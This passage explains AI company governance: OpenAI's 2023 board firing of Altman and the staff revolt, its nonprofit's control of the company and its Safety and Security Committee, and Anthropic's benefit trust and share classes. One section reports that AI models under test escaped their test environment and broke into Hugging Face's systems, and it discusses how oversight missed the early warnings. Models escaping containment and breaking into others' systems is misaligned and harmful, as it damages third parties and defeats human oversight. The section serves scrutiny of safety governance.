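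The company released only this summary and kept the report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. It did not disclose which accusations WilmerHale had examined or whether the lawyers thought Altman had lied to the board. Outsiders therefore have to rely on an account from a board that had already rehired him. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge.

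WilmerHale also found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. This finding does not rule out a broader concern about safety, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety tests have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them. In his memo, Sutskever had accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit really oversaw the business, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

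### Why the staff signed

Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, but they did, partly because the board told them almost nothing. Nadella couldn't get clear reasons either, and told the jury that the handling of the firing was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

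The directors had trouble explaining the firing because much of their evidence came from Murati, who would not support it publicly. Toner testified that Murati was watching to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". With Murati's support and a few verified examples, the board might have divided the staff. But the board's poor explanation accounts for the staff's anger better than for their threat to quit very well-paid jobs.

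Loyalty to Altman was the earliest motive for the revolt. On Friday night the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned along with several other researchers. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job, so its offer cannot have started the revolt. Loyalty is a much less convincing explanation for why 97% of the company signed the letter. One former employee who signed said that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" and thought the choice was between signing and the company dying.

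That person, quoted anonymously in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, also pointed to money. A tender offer was under way, due to end in early December, in which the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others would buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

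OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 that there was "zero support" for calling the staff's response a cash grab. A former employee called this a "blatant lie" and described many conversations at the time about how the firing would affect the employee share sale. Another employee conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said millions were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A few anonymous accounts can't establish why 747 employees signed the open letter. Still, far more employees had equity to lose than could have known Altman well, so money is a more plausible general motive than personal loyalty.

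Some people signed for the sake of the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had little reason to flatter OpenAI. Sutskever said he changed sides as a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, and denied worrying about his equity, which was worth about $4 billion. That Monday, people who cared about the mission and people who cared about the share sale could both want OpenAI to survive, so the signatures alone cannot show which motive was stronger.

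Pressure from colleagues probably increased the number of signatures. Some employees felt pushed to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. This pressure would explain the last few hundred signatures better than the first, because refusing stands out only when nearly everyone else has signed.

### An offer to everyone

*Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. But Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, and it already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have carried on with much the same work there.

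A small model shows why an offer to everyone is so much stronger than an offer to a few. All the figures in it are illustrative. An employee has equity worth E if the company stays healthy. A fraction p of that value survives the crisis, and p falls as more colleagues leave. The outside offer is worth M. Counting only money, the employee leaves if

M > p × E.

Suppose E is $1 million, M is $0.8 million, and p falls in a straight line from 0.9 if nobody else leaves to 0.2 if everybody else does.

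| Colleagues who leave | p | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | $900,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
| 10% | 0.83 | $830,000 | $800,000 | Stay |
| 20% | 0.76 | $760,000 | $800,000 | Leave |
| 100% | 0.20 | $200,000 | $800,000 | Leave |

An employee should leave if they expect more than one seventh of the staff, or 110 of 770 people, to leave, and should stay if they expect fewer. The same people with the same equity and the same offer can therefore all stay or all leave, depending on what they expect each other to do.

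Suppose Microsoft had offered jobs to only 50 senior people. If all 50 left, p would still be about 0.85, so even they would do better to stay. With an offer to all 770, departures can pass 110, and everyone knows that everyone else has the offer too.

The offer also has to be credible. If employees thought Microsoft had only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and valued a broken promise at nothing, M would be worth $400,000 to them and the tipping point would rise to about 550 people. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some thought it unlikely to happen, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*. Scott made the promise in public on Tuesday (Siegler, *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*), after nearly everyone had signed.

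Employees risked much less by signing than by leaving, however. If the board gave in, those who signed would keep equity worth $1 million and would not have to work at Microsoft, which most of them did not want to do. One former employee described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Calling that bluff would still have been dangerous for the board. If it had refused and each employee had expected 97% of the others to go, p would have dropped to about 0.22, and leaving would have been worth more than staying, even for people who had never meant to go and only half believed Microsoft.

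The real sums were larger. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a text that paying employees for their equity would cost Microsoft $25 billion, not counting Sutskever's. That averages more than $30 million per employee, though individual amounts varied widely. A typical equity package was worth about $2 million over four years. The model also considers only money. Loyalty to Altman would make Microsoft's offer more attractive, since he was going there too, and dislike of Microsoft would make it less attractive.

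The order of events fits the model fairly well. Resignations and threats on Friday and Saturday got the board to negotiate, but on Sunday it still appointed Shear. It gave in only after Nadella offered jobs to all employees and the letter came out. Fortune (2023) concluded that Nadella's offer had forced the board to give in, though the board also faced pressure from investors, who were exploring legal action. The threat did not work at once. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and three of them held out until Tuesday night.

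### A check on the board, or a safeguard that failed

The staff may have corrected a serious mistake. Four directors had removed the head of a large company on evidence they had barely checked, without hearing his side and without a successor who would defend the decision. The employees knew the company far better than the independent directors did, so they were well placed to judge what the firing would do to it, and they stopped the board from wrecking OpenAI. But they had not seen the evidence, so they had little basis for judging whether Altman had misled the board.

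On the other reading, money and dependence defeated a safeguard. OpenAI had given its independent directors no equity so that they could put the mission first, and McCauley had understood the nonprofit to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure denied Microsoft a vote, but employees still had their own financial stakes, and Microsoft was rich enough to hire them all. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He added that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. By that standard, the directors were doing their job if the accusations against Altman were broadly true.

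Both readings can be right, because the directors may have judged Altman correctly and still handled the firing badly. Better preparation might have prevented the decision from being reversed. In the model, the board needed to keep expected departures below 110, and an interim chief executive who supported the firing and could explain it might have done that. After Sunday, there was probably little the directors could have said to prevent the reversal.

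The directors could still have refused to bring Altman back. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Letting a company collapse makes the world safer only if its dangerous work also stops. In November 2023, much of that work would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no authority.

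## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls its company

The directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 sat on the board of a charity that managed all of OpenAI. That charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, but less directly. It appoints the directors of a separate company, OpenAI Group, and one of its committees can stop that company from releasing a model. OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control, and dropped that plan only after two state attorneys general intervened.

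### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary itself. OpenAI also reserved the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

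In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder, as *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that campaigned against the plan.

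OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. These accounts could both be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even if many investors decline, but the old structure had not cut OpenAI off from capital.

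On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that the company would still remove its profit caps. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
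|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion in shares, reportedly | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |
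| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special rule | No special rule |

### Who changed the plan

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan got out but before the company announced it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her office hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware seldom intervenes this way, and the cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Lawyers for both states argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring.

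Former staff and campaigners publicly opposed the plan. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. That month, Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to investigate and block the plan, and listed six safeguards the plan threatened. A separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups objected too.

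OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on its philanthropy. Fortune (2025) suggested that the purpose may have been to build public support for ending the nonprofit's control. If so, it didn't work, because in July the commission called OpenAI's technology "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, as reported in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. By then, OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end that control.

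When it did so, OpenAI credited civic leaders and its talks with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both accounts are self-serving, but the attorneys general were the only people involved who could represent the charity's beneficiaries in court and also negotiate terms with OpenAI. The campaigners probably mattered mostly by making it harder for the attorneys general to accept weak terms.

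The May announcement left a lot unresolved. The finance chief of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, said that "nothing has really changed". Not For Private Gain soon warned that five of its six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would disappear. It suggested writing the priority of the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation and letting the nonprofit fire the company's directors. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the nonprofit's power to fire directors in a letter that month. The October agreements also put the mission first, but only on safety and security. The group's suggestions may not have caused these changes, because Jennings, by her office's account, had been pressing for the mission's primacy since the start of her review.

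### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and California signed their agreement on October 27, 2025. Delaware obtained nearly identical commitments in a separate statement. In return, neither state objected to the deal. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a San Francisco court will settle any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The nonprofit's control rests on a special share class called Class N common stock. As long as the nonprofit holds it, only the nonprofit's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to do any of six things:

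- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder in particular.

For most decisions, OpenAI Group's directors apply the usual balancing test for a public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security issues, the company's certificate of incorporation must require them to consider only the mission. For example, a director who thinks a model is probably safe but would like three more weeks of testing cannot weigh the stockholders' lost profit against the risk, although a director of an ordinary PBC could.

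Financial considerations can still influence a director's decision indirectly. The director may sincerely believe that OpenAI needs the revenue to make AGI go well, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. Those are arguments about the mission, but an outsider would have trouble telling them from arguments about profit. The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to justify either delaying or going ahead.

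The scope of this rule is also unclear. The memorandum applies it to everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decide in that role, but doesn't otherwise define "safety and security issues". OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The group wants to know, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Lobbying is another unclear case. A company's decision to oppose a safety law to protect its sales would have consequences for safety, but its directors could plausibly call it a business matter.

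### The committee that can stop a release

When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the agreements, the SSC stays with the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what OpenAI Group does about safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

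Kolter cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they see on AI safety and security. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said that the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that arise when so many people use AI, not only existential ones.

OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if OpenAI Group released a model against the committee's orders. The nonprofit could presumably sue under the contract or replace the company's directors, but neither would remove copies that people had already made.

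The committee also depends on the board that created it. Boards can normally change who sits on their committees, and the memorandum does little to prevent that here. OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority, and the chair must be someone who sits only on the nonprofit's board. But if a majority of the nonprofit's directors disliked a halt, they could probably replace the members who had voted for it without changing the committee's authority.

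### Independence, reports and notice

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or manager, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a relationship does. The company must also have separate committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominating directors, each made up only of independent directors. As of September 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that these committees existed, according to Not For Private Gain.

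OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's default for public benefit corporations. The first report would have been due around late October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since.

The attorneys general get more regular information than the public does. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the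 nonprofit's expense.

If Bonta or a successor disliked a proposal, the state would have to persuade the nonprofit to drop it or go to court, because the agreement gives the state notice but no veto. Still, the state learns of these decisions before the charity makes them. The agreement also gives a state official specific requirements to enforce, and a missed report or a missing committee is much easier to prove than a failure to benefit humanity.

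### A charity with a quarter of the shares

When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. These percentages determine who gets the profits. The Class N shares give the Foundation alone the right to appoint directors, regardless of these percentages.

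Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. If all shares carry equal votes and the Foundation votes against removal, the other stockholders would need Microsoft and about 84% of the remaining shares, based on the October 2025 percentages. The Foundation would then choose the replacement and could pick somebody just as cautious, so investors would struggle to take over the company this way. The threat of removal might still make some directors less willing to annoy investors.

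The Foundation's stake has since changed in value and probably in size. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth around $190 billion. A more recent New York Times figure, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), is lower, at $167 billion, but still makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States.

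Whether the charity got a good price for giving up the profit caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI becomes a very successful but otherwise ordinary company, a 26% stake is far better than a 2% stake. If AGI makes it worth many times more than any company has ever been worth, the charity's old right to everything above the caps might have been worth more. Outsiders can't calculate the valuation at which that would happen, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full details of the caps.

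The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the charity a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The concern seems overstated for any one release. According to OpenAI, the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires, and a delay of a month or two would hardly affect the price 15 years on. The Foundation's ordinary stake is a bigger temptation, because nearly everything it hopes to pay for depends on the value of OpenAI's stock, including the initial $25 billion commitment described in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

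### Nine people on both boards

At the closing, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says this is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know much more about the business than separate charity trustees would, so they are less likely to approve executives' recommendations without scrutiny.

The disadvantage is that the people who supervise the company are mostly supervising themselves. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards, Nubank's founder David Vélez and BNY's chief executive Robin Vince, whose companies are both OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's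 Quora is a big OpenAI customer. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the boards may well satisfy the independence rule as written.

California's agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline more than a month early. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

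Christiano's appointment does not quite fit the wording of the memorandum, which refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. OpenAI had also said that one of its directors would "transition" off the company's board, but Christiano was new, and everyone who had served on both boards kept both seats. Delaware's version requires only that two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board, a condition now met. California is not known to have complained, and an outsider is arguably a better choice than a director who has just spent a year on the company's board.

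Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on AI safety for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

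Christiano's arrival gives Kolter an ally on the committee but changes the balance of votes on the Foundation's board only slightly. The Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them, all but Christiano and Kolter, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the two concluded that OpenAI Group's directors were neglecting the mission and had to be removed, they would need four more votes with everyone present, all from members of the board they wanted to replace.

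To address this conflict, the agreements require directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. The training might help a conscientious director who had not thought about the conflict, but it won't do much for one who has considered the issue and sees no conflict.

### Two delays, and few people to check the work

Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on May 12, 2026 is the best evidence so far that the SSC uses its powers. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

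This sworn testimony is evidence that the SSC has used its power, not just held it on paper. But Kolter heads the committee, so he was also vouching for his own work, and neither he nor OpenAI has publicly explained which models were delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI Group fully accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. In 2023 OpenAI's board learned how much authority it had only when it made a decision that the executives, staff and investors all hated, and the SSC is not known to have made such a decision yet.

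The committee's requests for data are probably important because its members have other jobs and have to judge models that OpenAI's own staff have spent months building and testing. If the committee can delay a release until it gets an answer, the company has a reason to answer quickly. But the committee also needs to know what to ask, which is easier with its own staff.

There is no public sign that they do. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced mostly work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the nonprofit's legal role in overseeing safety. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety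 research, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. Even so, his description is odd, because he chairs both boards and the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

The SSC can get help from OpenAI Group, which must give the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This arrangement is generous for running a charity but weaker for oversight, because borrowed employees would be checking the work of the people who promote and pay them. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI has also shut down a seven-person team that promoted the mission inside the company and moved its members to other teams.

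### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. The company called the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control and published a technical report on it in August. That month it also paused some training and testing until the work met stricter security requirements, and promised to update its safety framework. These are appropriate steps after an accident, but they don't show what the committee knew beforehand.

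Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, its staff connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed the problem and resumed such tests three days later. It took about a week to realise that its models were behind the break-in. The group asks whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures, and whether the people making these choices considered only the mission, as the agreements require of directors.

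Nobody outside OpenAI can answer either question yet. The committee may have known, looked into it and agreed with the staff, but it seems more likely that the early warnings never reached it. Kolter has a right to whatever OpenAI Group's board receives, but a board would not normally hear that some engineers had patched a server and restarted a test. And for the week in which the company itself had not noticed, it had nothing to pass on. If this is what happened, the committee's main problem was that it lacked the information to know it should use its power to halt.

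The case also exposed a limit in OpenAI's safeguards. The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage before release. The committee also formally oversees how OpenAI develops models, and its approval right covers safety and security actions in general, so it could probably have stopped the tests. But a release happens on a known date and comes with a final review, while training and testing go on all the time, so somebody has to notice a problem and decide it is worth the committee's attention.

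*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. According to the same report, the SSC has the final say over releases such as Astra, a model that OpenAI put out in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. OpenAI had said that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework calls for the strictest safeguards. The committee must therefore have approved the release or at least chosen not to stop it. It may have had good reasons, but it has not published them.

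### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to those plans. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new investors would buy ordinary shares and the right to appoint directors would stay with the Class N stock. OpenAI Group would probably count as a "controlled company" and could skip the stock exchange's rule on independent directors, but would still have to follow the similar rule in its agreement with California.

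A stock market listing would help outsiders in some ways. OpenAI Group would have to file its certificate of incorporation publicly and warn investors about financial risks, such as the power of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a product launch. It might well have to publish the contract with the SSC too. Stockholders would also need a much smaller stake to sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

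The pressure on directors would also grow. A delay that now bothers a few large investors could cut the company's market value by billions of dollars in an afternoon, reducing the Foundation's wealth and the value of employees' shares. The mission-only rule protects directors from lawsuits over such a delay, but not from pressure by investors and employees.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's rights will survive a listing. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N powers, and the Foundation would have to notify the states first. But the California Attorney General's memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and several of the protections last only as long as the nonprofit holds it. Bankers preparing a listing might argue that the shares would sell for more without a charity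 in charge, and that the charity could do more good with tens of billions more to spend. The Foundation's directors would have to judge that argument by the mission alone, though nine of the eleven would also be directors of the company about to list. If they accepted it, the attorneys general would have 21 days' notice to decide whether to sue.

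## How Anthropic divides votes among a trust, its founders and its employees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. This is a private arrangement, whereas a charity appoints OpenAI's directors under agreements with two state attorneys general. The trust now shares power with Anthropic's founders and other employees. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and created a special class of stock for its other employees.

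### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the present one in 2023. In that announcement, Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A dangerous model could harm anyone, but the general public can't bargain with an AI company over its terms as customers and suppliers can. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors can consider the public's interests. But stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary PBC, and Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to someone else.

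Most trusts hold property for particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the LTBT is instead a purpose trust, whose trustees must pursue an aim. Their aim, which the company shares, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. One drawback is that a purpose trust has no beneficiary with a personal reason to sue trustees who do nothing.

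The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which carries no claim on Anthropic's profits but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a majority within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its products have large effects on society. The board later grew to seven directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

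Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A majority of them can fill an empty seat after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. The committee cannot veto an appointment, but the notice gives management a chance to object beforehand.

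The trustees choose their own successors, so an investor or chief executive can't simply install friendlier ones. This also makes it hard to replace trustees who lose interest or grow too close to the company.

### Trustees and directors in 2026

Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who still serves. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was also an original trustee.

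The trust's membership changed repeatedly during 2026, so accounts from different months disagree. On July 9, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. The fourth current trustee is Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

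Trustees hold no Anthropic equity and are supposed to be independent of management. Cuéllar's move shows a gap in that independence, because a trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar, but a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) has the best public list of who elected each director. Its author, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out the list from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood on October 7, before the company's listing.

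| Who elects the directors | Before the listing (October 7, 2026) | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Three directors, by a general vote in which the founders have a majority |
| Investors with preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | None of their own |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat | Four directors |

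Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is Daniela Amodei's brother. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell worked in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had appointed him.

Until the listing, investors with preferred stock had their own director. The general vote now fills that seat, and the founders can win any general vote.

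Jay Kreps resigned in May from a board seat that the trust fills, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so if the trust's three directors had voted to halt a model and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust had the right to a majority throughout and could have filled the seat, but for more than four months its directors were not a majority of the board.

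Something similar could happen again even if the trustees do not neglect their duties. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever holds that approval could reject every candidate, leaving the trust with three of the seven directors.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock. The company repeated them in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), just before it priced the shares.

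| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
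| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The percentages for Classes A and F are shares of the general vote, which covers most questions that go to stockholders. They do not apply to the trust's four seats, where the trust has the only ordinary vote, so those seats cannot be added to the founders' 50.1%.

By Zinner's account, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, but neither could use those shares in the general vote because they were Class N. Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, all in Class N stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund for charitable giving (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Those shares don't affect the balance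 of votes as long as the fund keeps them.

The offering closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, so investors paid about $93.5 billion for part of the 49.9%. The prospectus warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

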